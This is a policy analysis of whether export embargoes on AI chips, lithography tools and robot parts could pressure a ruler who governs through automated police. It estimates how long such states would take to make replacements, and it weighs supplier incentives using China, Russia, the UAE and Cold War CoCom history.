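A regime that nobody will supply can repair its machines for a while, but it eventually has to make new ones itself. China has got furthest in making its own accelerators, but its factories still depend on imported tools. A small country could probably assemble its own drones within a year or two, but would probably need about a decade to make even an old-fashioned accelerator, unless AI enormously sped up factory construction.

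### Four degrees of self-sufficiency

A state can be self-sufficient in a product to four degrees, each harder to reach than the one before.

1. It can run the equipment it has, which takes electricity, operators and working software.
2. It can repair that equipment, using salvaged or home-made parts.
3. It can make replacements that do the same job, even if foreign versions are much better.
4. It can keep pace with the frontier, so that its newest equipment is about as good as anyone's.

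A country's self-sufficiency can differ from one product to the next. It might make its own drones but be unable to repair the machines in its chip factory.

A ruler may need only to run, repair and replace his equipment to hold power at home. Keeping pace with foreign hardware, as with foreign AI models, matters mainly in a conflict with another state.

The replacement chips could use quite an old design. Google's first TPU, which it began using in 2015, was a 28-nanometre chip that performed up to 92 trillion simple calculations a second. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion. On paper, about 430,000 of the old chips would match the owning state's minimum of 20,000 accelerators, if those were H100s. At 75 watts each, the old chips would draw about 32 megawatts, a little over twice as much as the H100s. They would match faces well, but they would run large language models poorly because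 that TPU read its memory about a hundred times more slowly than an H100.

Making that many chips would take very little factory time. A standard wafer has room for about 175 chips of that size, so if half of them worked, the whole set would need about 5,000 wafers. Large fabs process more than that in a week. But the small state would need a complete fab, with every tool and chemical, before it could make the first chip.

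### China's accelerators and memory

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will ship. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, also puts the share at 4 per cent for 2026 and projects that it will fall to 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei makes four million chips that year. Huawei admitted in September that supply still could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

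These shares would discourage a company trying to beat Nvidia, but a ruler would care more about having enough chips for his police. The owning state's minimum is 20,000 accelerators for ten million people, or two per thousand. At the same ratio, China would need 2.8 million. Huawei's 2026 output would supply almost a third of the computing power of that many H100s. Once China had the full stock, if it lost 4 per cent a year, it would need replacements equal to only 112,000 H100s annually.

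Part of this output relies on foreign memory that will run out. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to have used up the stockpile by the end of 2026. About 510,000 of the year's 1.5 million chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks, and only about 240,000 use Chinese ones. The estimate of smuggled stacks is speculative, because Epoch AI infers it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

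The remaining 750,000 chips are a version called the 950PR, which probably uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. A language model first reads a whole request, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer piece by piece, fetching its weights from memory each time. Huawei designed the 950PR for the reading stage, where slow memory matters less. The chip might suit a police system quite well, because such a system would read millions of messages and write a line or two about a few of them.

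If Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, it could still have made about 990,000 chips in 2026, with the computing power of roughly 500,000 H100s. That assumes the 950PR's memory is Chinese, which Epoch AI thinks is likely. Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory is growing fast. CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to it at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month in 2028.

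China is much further from keeping pace with the most advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, because SMIC can't move beyond processes in the 5 to 7 nanometre class. Huawei plans to put more silicon into each package and, from 2030, to stack layers of circuits.

A chipmaker with a weak process can also get a larger share of working chips by making them smaller. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so a larger chip is more likely to have one. In an example from Epoch AI, a process in which 70 per cent of chips work at 137 square millimetres would produce only 12 per cent working chips at 800. Huawei reduced its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in 2025 to about 400 in 2026. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that would raise the share of working dies from about 18 to 35 per cent. A small state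 could make its chips smaller still and use more of them.

### China's chipmaking tools

Chinese suppliers provided 23.2 per cent of China's chipmaking equipment in 2025, up from 8 per cent in 2021, according to Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026), which projects 39 per cent for 2030. Van Gerven's *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026) reports a higher figure for 2025, 35 per cent, from China's semiconductor industry association. The association may count differently, and it has an interest in a high number. Van Gerven also reports that chipmakers must buy half of their new equipment at home to get approval for expansions. Chinese firms have gained most in etching and thin-film deposition, but Yole Group finds that China still depends on foreign vendors for lithography and the most demanding inspection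 tools.

That has begun to change for one important kind of lithography machine. Immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water, which lets them print finer patterns. They can print 28-nanometre chips with one exposure per layer, and chips as fine as 7 nanometres by exposing the same layer several times. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) carries a Reuters report from July that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had started making them. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* (2026) reports that some critical parts of the Chinese machines come from Japan.

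Forecasters disagree about how soon China can produce lithography machines in volume. Analysts at the bank UBS expect high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* bases its estimate on ASML's history and puts commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. That forecast dates from June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna, but five machines that still need testing are not enough to refute it.

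A ruler who only wanted chips for his police would not need to make them on a commercial scale. If each of the 5,000 wafers in the TPU example needed 40 exposures, one machine making 100 exposures an hour could finish them all in less than three months. Five slow and unreliable machines might be enough, although they would ruin a company competing with TSMC.

The most advanced chips are made with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which only ASML sells. China completed a prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). It produces EUV light but had not made working chips when Reuters reported on it that December. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

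Other evidence suggests a longer wait. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a 15-watt EUV light source that it says is 90 per cent Chinese. The light sources in ASML's machines produce several hundred watts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production three to five years away. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract money or to persuade Washington that its controls are useless. UBS also expects no viable machine within a decade, and the AI Futures Project's forecast points to the late 2030s.

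China makes replacements for its accelerators but can't fully maintain the machines that print them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* notes that a ban on servicing would hit the installed ASML machines on which all of China's advanced chip production depends. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Chinese chip executives have also named design software and silicon wafers as weak points.

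### Russia and the cost of a complete supply chain

Russia's economy is far smaller than China's, though much larger than the owning state's would be. The country's largest chipmaker, Mikron, mostly makes chips at 90 nanometres and above. Russian firms such as Baikal Electronics and MCST designed better processors, but they had TSMC make them, and TSMC stopped after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That year the government drafted a plan to spend about 3.2 trillion roubles, then worth $38 billion, on its electronics industry by 2030, and to make 28-nanometre chips by then.

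In May 2024 a deputy industry minister, Vasily Shpak, announced that Russia had assembled its first domestic lithography machine. It prints at 350 nanometres, which the leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. That is good enough for some power and control chips but far too coarse for accelerators. Even at 90 nanometres, a chip has room for only about a tenth as many circuits as at 28, so matching the 430,000 TPUs would take more than four million chips and far more electricity.

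Although Russia inherited factories, engineers and a strong tradition in physics from the Soviet Union, it planned to take eight years to reach a generation of chips that Taiwan mastered around 2011. In the meantime it has built its drones with smuggled foreign chips. A smaller state would presumably also rely on smuggled chips for as long as it could.

In April 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, published the best-known estimate of what a complete supply chain would cost. They calculated that if every major region became fully self-sufficient, the regions would together have to invest at least $1 trillion up front, and chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 per cent. The calculation assumed only enough capacity for the chips these regions used in 2019, so it leaves out growth in demand for AI since then.

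A ruler who needs only enough chips for his police force could bear a 65 per cent price rise, but he could not cut the cost of building the industry in proportion. Many of the costs are fixed, because he needs one of every tool whether he makes a thousand wafers or a million. ASML alone draws on 5,100 suppliers, and one EUV machine contains more than 100,000 components. If a middle-income country of ten million people produced $150 billion a year, even a tenth of the $1 trillion would take two thirds of a year's output. He could save most of it by making older types of chip with used tools, but he would then depend on foreigners for spare parts.

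### Could AI remove the need for trade?

These projects all relied on human engineers. A state with millions of tireless AI workers might do better. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, takes this idea further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he presents as speculative. He asks whether the leading country in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output.

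At present, countries grow roughly exponentially. If two of them grow at the same rate, the larger stays larger by the same factor. Davidson argues that AGI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour by building chips and robots, and use that labour to produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. (He acknowledges that most economists expect no such acceleration.) In his simplest model, output after time *t* is

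Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is the same for every country. Take two countries, one twice the size of the other. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has not even doubled, and the gap between them has widened from 2 to 1 to about 11 to 1.

Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other. It would first need to produce more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might raise its share that far, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

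The objection most relevant to embargoes is that no country makes everything it needs. The model treats output as a single quantity, but a real economy needs roads, lithography machines, solar panels and much else. Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could produce more chips. As an illustration, he supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third.

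He replies that such a loss might be worth bearing. If every country's output fell by the same factor, a country with more than half of the total would keep that majority and still be on course to outgrow the rest. It could threaten to leave in order to get better terms of trade. He thinks it would more plausibly withdraw gradually, so that its output grew more slowly than it might have but never fell. In an economy that doubled every year, or eventually every week, it would soon make up the loss.

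The reply works much better for a superpower than for the owning state. In the same model, an economy one hundredth the size of the leading country's would grow by less than 1 per cent while the leading country's grew tenfold. A small country that cut itself off would fall too far behind to catch up, and would have to rediscover ASML's work with far fewer people and machines. Its government might still keep control of the population, but only if the leading country left it alone.

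The threefold fall is also an average, so a state could lose one essential product entirely. If a producing state made 2,400 accelerators a year and its output fell to a third, it would still make 800, exactly enough to replace annual losses of 4 per cent from a minimum stock of 20,000. But if it lost its only source of memory for those accelerators, it would make none, no matter how well its other factories were doing.

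Davidson worries more about another objection, that lagging countries can copy the leader. For a ruler under embargo, this is the most encouraging part of the essay. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to stop other countries from getting chips or robots and taking them apart to learn from them. China's experience with EUV only partly supports him. Its engineers had older ASML machines to dismantle, but Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees.

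### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines how quickly AI could expand a country's factories and describes three stages.

AI would begin by directing human workers. It could watch them through cameras and microphones, advise each one in real time and reorganise whole factories. The note estimates that better individual work would double output, better management would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again, for a total gain of about tenfold. Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots. A network of factories would make the parts for the machines that make the parts, so no single robot would need to copy itself. In the last stage, very small machines would build things almost atom by atom, and the stock of machines might double in days or weeks.

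The most important estimate for an embargo is how fast robots could multiply at the start, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it. Forethought's main answer is about a year per doubling. One calculation starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced goods worth about half the value of its buildings and machines. A factory system that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years, and better management by AI might shorten that. The other calculation is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months, but new factories and the cost of hurrying lengthen this to a year or two. The note is rough, and a sentence in its appendix says the first doubling would take a few years.

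The first stage relies on large numbers of people doing manual work, so the ruler would depend most on his subjects' labour while he was trying to replace it. They could strike or work badly, though a system that tracked every hand movement would make slacking hard to hide.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) start from existing factories and components.

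| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The pace for humanoids is the least reliable, because most buyers so far want them for research or publicity. To estimate the effect of a surge in demand, Denain and Rivière looked at tanks, fighter planes and synthetic rubber in the Second World War, and at drones and shells in the war in Ukraine. They conclude that a similar shock could cut the doubling time to 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for mature products such as drones and arms.

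Precision gears would then become the tightest limit. A humanoid in the study's parts list needs six planetary gears for joints such as the thighs, and the world makes about three million a year. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids or 750,000 quadrupeds a year, if all the gears went into one type. Gear makers could perhaps expand output 10 to 30 times under extreme demand, but new factories take at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable if the surge comes at the end of 2027.

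The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Forethought's first doubling, in about a year, is within the range that Denain and Rivière get from past emergencies, although Forethought counts the stock of machines and they count yearly production. Denain and Rivière also assume human managers and mostly leave out robots that build robots, so their figures describe the years before an industrial explosion and can't rule one out. But both studies assume that manufacturers can buy parts and materials, which an embargoed state could not be sure of doing.

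The worldwide limit on gear production would hardly affect the owning state. Replacing 300 ground robots a year would take at most 12,000 precision gears, if each robot were a humanoid with 40 of them, and the world makes about 17 million a year. But if nobody would sell the state gears, it would struggle to make those 12,000 itself. Drones are easier to make. Ukraine's manufacturers began in small workshops and grew to produce more than two million first-person-view drones a year, though they relied heavily on imported components.

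### What AI workers could not quickly replace

AI can do the thinking involved in building an industry quickly and in parallel, but much of what the state would lack is something other than thinking. The owning state's 10,000 surplus accelerators would equal about 1,250 human minds by the rough conversion used for its police, or perhaps 5,000 engineers if each mind worked around the clock. That is comparable to China's EUV project, which employs thousands of engineers.

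Robot gears, for example, need an accuracy of a few thousandths of a millimetre, so the machine that grinds them, and the bearings and screws inside it, must be at least as accurate. An AI could design an excellent grinder within a day, but the state would still have to make it with the tools it had. It could use each machine to build a slightly better one, as the engineers of the industrial revolution did over several generations. AI might reduce that to years, but buying a used grinder through a middleman would be much faster.

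Pure materials present a similar problem. Chipmakers need silicon, gases and chemicals with almost no contamination, and the plants that purify them form a separate industry. One of these chemicals is photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that takes the pattern in lithography. China has the world's largest chemical industry and had been working on the problem for years, but in May 2026 *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported only "significant progress" in the potential to produce photoresist at home.

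Tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and seldom write down, is harder to assess. China offered experts signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 and gave some recruits false names to keep the EUV project secret. It also has about 100 recent graduates taking apart and reassembling lithography parts, with a camera filming each desk. Recordings like these could one day train an AI. The sensors that Forethought imagines on factory workers would collect much more data, but a state with no chip industry has no experienced workers to record.

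Even brilliant engineers have to wait for test results. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the accelerator that uses it. If a new factory needed ten complete trials, each based on the results of the last, they would take more than four years. AI could run many variations at once and replace some trials with simulations, but it could not speed up the physical processing of a wafer. The mirrors in an EUV machine also take months to produce. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. A state copying the technology would need less time, because it would already know that the method works and roughly what the finished machine looks like.

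### Estimates of replacement time

The ranges below are rough judgements, based on the assumption that the regime starts on the day of the cutoff, its engineers work at ordinary human speed, and nobody sells it the finished product. The producing state resembles China in 2026. It already makes accelerators and robots but relies on imported lithography machines.

| What the regime has to make | Owning state | Producing state |
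|---|---|---|
| Patrol drones, from bought motors, batteries and chips | 6 months to 2 years | No delay |
| Ground robots, including their gears | 3 to 8 years | Up to 2 years |
| Older accelerators, on used foreign tools | 8 to 15 years | No delay |
| Immersion lithography machines | Over 20 years | 2 to 10 years |
| EUV machines | Not a realistic aim | 4 to 13 years |

The estimate for older accelerators starts at eight years because Russia, which already had a chip industry, planned to take that long to get from 90 to 28 nanometres. The range for the producing state's immersion machines runs from the early end of UBS's forecast to the mid-2030s date given by the AI Futures Project. The range for EUV runs from the 2030 date given to Reuters to the late 2030s. The figures for drones and robots are based on the time it takes to build a factory, plus time for the owning state to learn to make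 gears.

Advanced AI would shorten these times by less than its speed suggests. If the owning state needed eleven years to make its own accelerators, five might go to design, training and fault-finding, three to construction and three to test runs. If AI did the first group of tasks ten times as fast, the total would fall to six and a half years. If it also halved the time for construction and test runs, the total would fall to three and a half. This division is invented, but any plausible one gives a similar result, because the slow physical steps soon take up most of the time.

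That saving could decide whether an embargo works. The owning state's accelerators would last about ten years if it lost 4 per cent a year, and about four years if it lost 9 per cent. If the work went at human speed, the state would probably run short before its own chips arrived. With AI that also halved the physical work, it might just make its own chips in time at either rate of loss, provided it could get the used tools. The suppliers' best response would be to block the tools and their spare parts.

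A cutoff of lithography machines would take much longer to endanger the producing state, because its installed machines would keep making chips until they broke down, and the last of those chips would work for years afterwards. If the machines lasted five years without service and the accelerators another ten, the ruler would have fifteen years to produce his own immersion machine. Even the slowest forecast in the table has China producing one sooner than that. His chips would fall far behind Nvidia's in the meantime, but the police could still use them for facial recognition.

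## Whether suppliers would cut the supply and whether the ruler would yield

Suppliers would probably cut off a hostile ruler, but they would have good reasons to keep supplying a useful one. A ruler running short of chips would give way only if he expected the supply to resume and thought he could survive the concession. The evidence about suppliers comes from the Cold War and recent chip deals. The claims about the ruler are mostly theory, because nobody has bargained with a state ruled through AI.

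### CoCom's leaks and defections

The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran a joint technology embargo against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. They coordinated it through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods. CoCom was never based on a treaty, and its members could ask for exceptions.

The embargo may have slowed the Soviet Union, but some technology still got through. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge of export controls that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal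 foreign technology.

CoCom's own members helped weaken its export controls. During the détente of the 1970s they requested thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. The Japanese manufacturer Toshiba at first refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were already selling similar ones. Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg then supplied machines that a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers.

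In the early 1980s the United States tried to force its allies to stop working on a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to foreign companies. European governments told those companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their Soviet contracts. The embargo had little effect on the Soviet Union, but the French foreign minister warned that the dispute could be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance.

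### Reasons to keep selling

A small dictatorship would be much cheaper to embargo than the Soviet Union was. The dictatorship might need 2,000 accelerators a year, worth $50 million at $25,000 each, and few companies would lobby hard to keep such a customer. But CoCom's members feared a Soviet attack, whereas a ruler who used his machines only on his own people would not threaten his suppliers. Governments might join such a cheap embargo but care too little about the country to enforce it.

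Sales to a rich country are harder to give up. In 2025 sources told Reuters that the United States might let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year (KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). Even at the price of an H100, the chips would be worth $12.5 billion a year.

The American government also has strategic reasons to sell. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the contest with China as a "compute marathon" that the United States can win only by building more data centres with partners abroad. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology. If the American government expects Huawei to take any customer it turns away, it will see an embargo as helping China.

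Similar pressures have weakened the controls on China itself. The Biden administration gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep supplying their Chinese factories. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain advanced chips bound for China and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

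Repression has sometimes led a supplier to act. The United States has blacklisted many Chinese companies for supporting surveillance and repression, particularly of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. But China was already the United States' main rival, so this is weak evidence that Washington would do the same to a friendly government that used the same surveillance cameras.

### The bargain with the United Arab Emirates

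The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that depends on imported AI chips, has accepted a series of American conditions to get them. It is not an AI-ruled state, but its bargain is a useful example of what a supplier asks for.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to build a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. The UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, to bring its security regulations closer to American ones, and to stop anyone diverting the chips. That November, Washington let the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition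 that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

A July 2026 rule went much further, allowing the Emirati government, including its armed forces, to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42 and Core42 among the companies with the same privilege. But two Emirati AI companies must apply again to keep their approval if they have not "become US companies" by 6 April 2027. Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), notes that the rule does not define this phrase, and expects other Gulf states to get similar deals.

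The deadline is clever bargaining because approval lapses unless the companies comply, so Washington doesn't have to punish an ally. The Emirates has good reason to comply, since it wants its AI industry to grow and will need new chips every year.

A ruler who wanted only an automated police force would have less reason to comply once the first shipments had arrived. G42's allowance of 35,000 chips is larger than the owning state's stock. If that state started with 35,000 chips and lost 4 per cent of them a year, it would stay above the 20,000 its minimum force needs for more than 13 years. A supplier that wants to keep leverage over such a ruler has to set conditions before it delivers, or deliver slowly.

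The Emirati case is also discouraging because the public terms of supply cover security, smuggling, investment and company ownership but do not limit how the government polices its own residents. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States as reasons for the new privileges. The rule also lifts restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have required many buyers to promise not to use chips for human rights violations, but in July the head of BIS told Congress that the administration no longer planned to replace it.

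### Suppliers that back the ruler

Foreign leverage protects a ruler's subjects only if the foreign government wants to protect them, and it may prefer the ruler. One forum author argues that AI-enabled coups will happen first in countries that import AI, where a foreign government or AI company would help a small group take power in exchange for minerals, market access or political support. The author adds that the safeguards that restrain the company at home might not apply abroad, citing Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department over mass surveillance, in which the company insisted on protections for Americans but not for people elsewhere.

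This is a prediction, but foreign involvement in domestic power struggles is older than AI. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow the elected president of Guatemala, whose land reform had taken land from the American company United Fruit. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied this. Neither case involved automated soldiers. Advanced AI would let a foreign backer supply much more of the force without sending troops.

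Open cooperation between security services can also give a supplier a reason to keep the ruler's AI systems running. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a joint team of American and Emirati specialists in Abu Dhabi that works on intelligence support and regional security monitoring. Such a team may have good reasons to exist, but a supplier that gets intelligence from a surveillance system would lose it by cutting the system off.

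The people who decide on exports may have private interests too. The July rule commits the government to "favorably review" chip exports involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company affiliated with President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called for the commerce secretary to testify. This does not prove that the investment influenced the rule, but a ruler who could enrich a supplier's leaders would have another way to protect his supply of chips.

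A foreign patron would have an unusually strong hold over a ruler whose automated police need imported chips and parts. A dictator with human soldiers can lose his patron and still have an army that speaks his language and depends on him for pay, but this ruler would have to keep the patron happy or find another. He would depend on a foreign government instead of his own officers, and would be no more answerable to the population.

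Suppliers' choices also affect which rulers could automate at all. A government that Washington distrusts already has trouble buying 20,000 accelerators. The rulers most likely to reach their minimum force are those whom at least one major supplier trusts, tolerates or supports, and that supplier is least likely to cut them off. Successful embargoes against hostile states are therefore a poor guide to what suppliers would do about an established AI-ruled state. Suppliers do change their minds after an election or a televised massacre, but by then the ruler may own enough machines to hold out until the next election, which could reverse the policy.

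### How using a lever wears it out

Even a supplier willing to act might hesitate, because threatening a cutoff encourages customers to leave. Fear of losing GPS led Europe and China to build their own systems. Europe's Galileo began service in 2016, and China's BeiDou covered the whole world by 2020. The United States lost its leverage over about two decades, and it lost it over every country, not just those that built alternatives. An ordinary phone can now use several systems, so even a small country that has never launched a satellite is protected against losing GPS.

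The same could happen with chips. The owning state could not build its own Nvidia, but China might do so in response to American controls and then sell to the owning state. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that after the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, every state without a leading AI developer has to treat access as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. Threats against large countries therefore give them a reason to develop their own technology, which they could then sell to smaller states.

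Camba (2026) argues in *The Burn and the Choke* that American chip controls will last much longer than China's controls on rare earths. A rare-earth ban does most of its damage at the start. It raises prices, which makes mines and refineries elsewhere profitable, and companies in the West developed the refining technology decades ago. After China's dispute with Japan in 2010, some prices rose about tenfold and Japan found other suppliers. A ban also hurts China's own magnet makers, because traders hoard material and domestic prices rise.

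Camba argues that chips differ because they keep improving. By the time a country has copied one accelerator, Nvidia is selling a better one, which it funds through worldwide sales. Selling China slightly inferior chips can even strengthen American leverage by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American hardware and software. Camba cites an estimate that about 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, accounting for only 6 to 10 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity.

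*Hard Then, Harder Now* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that control of a chokepoint works best at first, before the target adapts. Both arguments are about competition between great powers, and Camba's is less convincing for an AI-ruled state. A faster chip from Nvidia renews the pressure on a company that has to compete with the best, but the ruler's old accelerators match faces as well as before. The 140,000 smuggled chips that made little difference to China would be seven times the minimum the owning state needs.

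### Minerals as a counter-lever

To break up an embargo, China's hold on rare earths only has to last longer than the suppliers' patience. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of chip design software and the H20 chip to China. By August it had allowed both again, reportedly because China agreed to relax its controls on critical minerals. Camba also acknowledges that China's threats in October got the United States to pause its rule on subsidiaries.

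China has kept the ability to apply this pressure. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of its October 2025 controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that a separate pause, on restrictions on sales of critical minerals to the United States, ends on 27 January. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China never suspended the licence requirements it introduced in April 2025 for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which robot motors need.

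Camba expects new refineries outside China to weaken China's leverage over minerals by the early 2030s, though more slowly for dysprosium and terbium. If the owning state lost 9 per cent of its accelerators a year, an embargo that began in January 2027 would have to continue until about spring 2031. For most of that time, China could still respond by restricting mineral exports. It might do so for a valued ally, but probably not for an unimportant client, because each ban harms Chinese manufacturers and speeds up the search for alternatives.

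The ruler could also have leverage of his own. Just Security advises governments that fear AI coercion to become indispensable to some part of the supply chain. The advice is meant for friendly countries, but a dictator could follow it just as well if he controlled an important mine or a sovereign wealth fund that finances American data centres.

### When the ruler would give way

A threat works only if the ruler believes that conceding will restore his supply, and a simple calculation shows how firmly he has to believe it. Suppose he cares only about staying in power. Let *h* be his chance of surviving if he refuses a demand, *c* his chance of surviving the concession itself, and *p* the chance that the supplier then restores the supply. If the supplier breaks its promise, he is back to *h*. He should concede only if

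*c* × (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *h*) > *h*.

A ruler might have an even chance of survival if he refuses a supplier's demand. If he is 90 per cent sure that the supply will resume once he complies, he should accept any demand that he has more than a 53 per cent chance of surviving. If he is only 20 per cent sure, he needs an 83 per cent chance. If he doesn't believe the supplier's promise to resume supply at all, he should refuse every demand. These figures are invented, and a real ruler may misjudge all three chances, but they show how much leverage a supplier loses by being unreliable.

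A ruler could have many reasons to doubt an American promise. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 partly to get its banks back into SWIFT, and lost access again three years later after the United States left the agreement. Several countries would have to keep their word, and any of them might find a new reason for sanctions. Just Security proposes formal agreements that guarantee access to AI, modelled on the arrangements oil-importing countries made after the 1973 crisis, but says none exists yet.

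Suppliers could make a promise more believable by carrying it out in stages. They might release 500 AI chips when the ruler freed a group of prisoners and another 500 when he let in foreign journalists. Neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. A third country could hold the chips in the meantime, so that a change of government in the supplier country would not stop the delivery.

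Staged deliveries would suit small demands but would not persuade a ruler to give up his automated police. If he thought dismantling it left him a 40 per cent chance of survival, he would do better to refuse, even if he completely trusted the promise of more chips. The chips would be of little use to him once he had given up the machines that used them. He would want safety from prosecution and revenge, which a government that controls chip exports may be unable to guarantee. So he might well accept years of decay, because the embargo might collapse or a new supplier might appear.

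Human rights groups and exiles would probably want the largest concession first. A supplier that followed their wishes might get nothing, while one that asked for the release of a few hundred prisoners might succeed and leave the system of control intact. (Those prisoners would still be free.)

### Bargaining early or striking early

A slow decline gives the ruler some reason to bargain soon. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, a state that owns its machines would lose half of its computing power above the minimum it needs within about two years. The ruler's position is strongest at the start, when he can still credibly say he will wait. He can also exaggerate how many of his machines work, because outsiders have to guess.

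For the same reason, the supplier may prefer to delay. If it expects better terms in the third year, it has little reason to accept modest ones in the first. If it does accept them, the ruler has to worry that it will demand more once he is weaker. He could protect himself by asking for several years' worth of spares in advance. If he got 8,000 more accelerators at the start of the embargo, ran only the 20,000 he needed and kept the rest unplugged as spares, the owning state could last ten years at that rate of loss. But the supplier would then have given away most of its leverage to get the deal.

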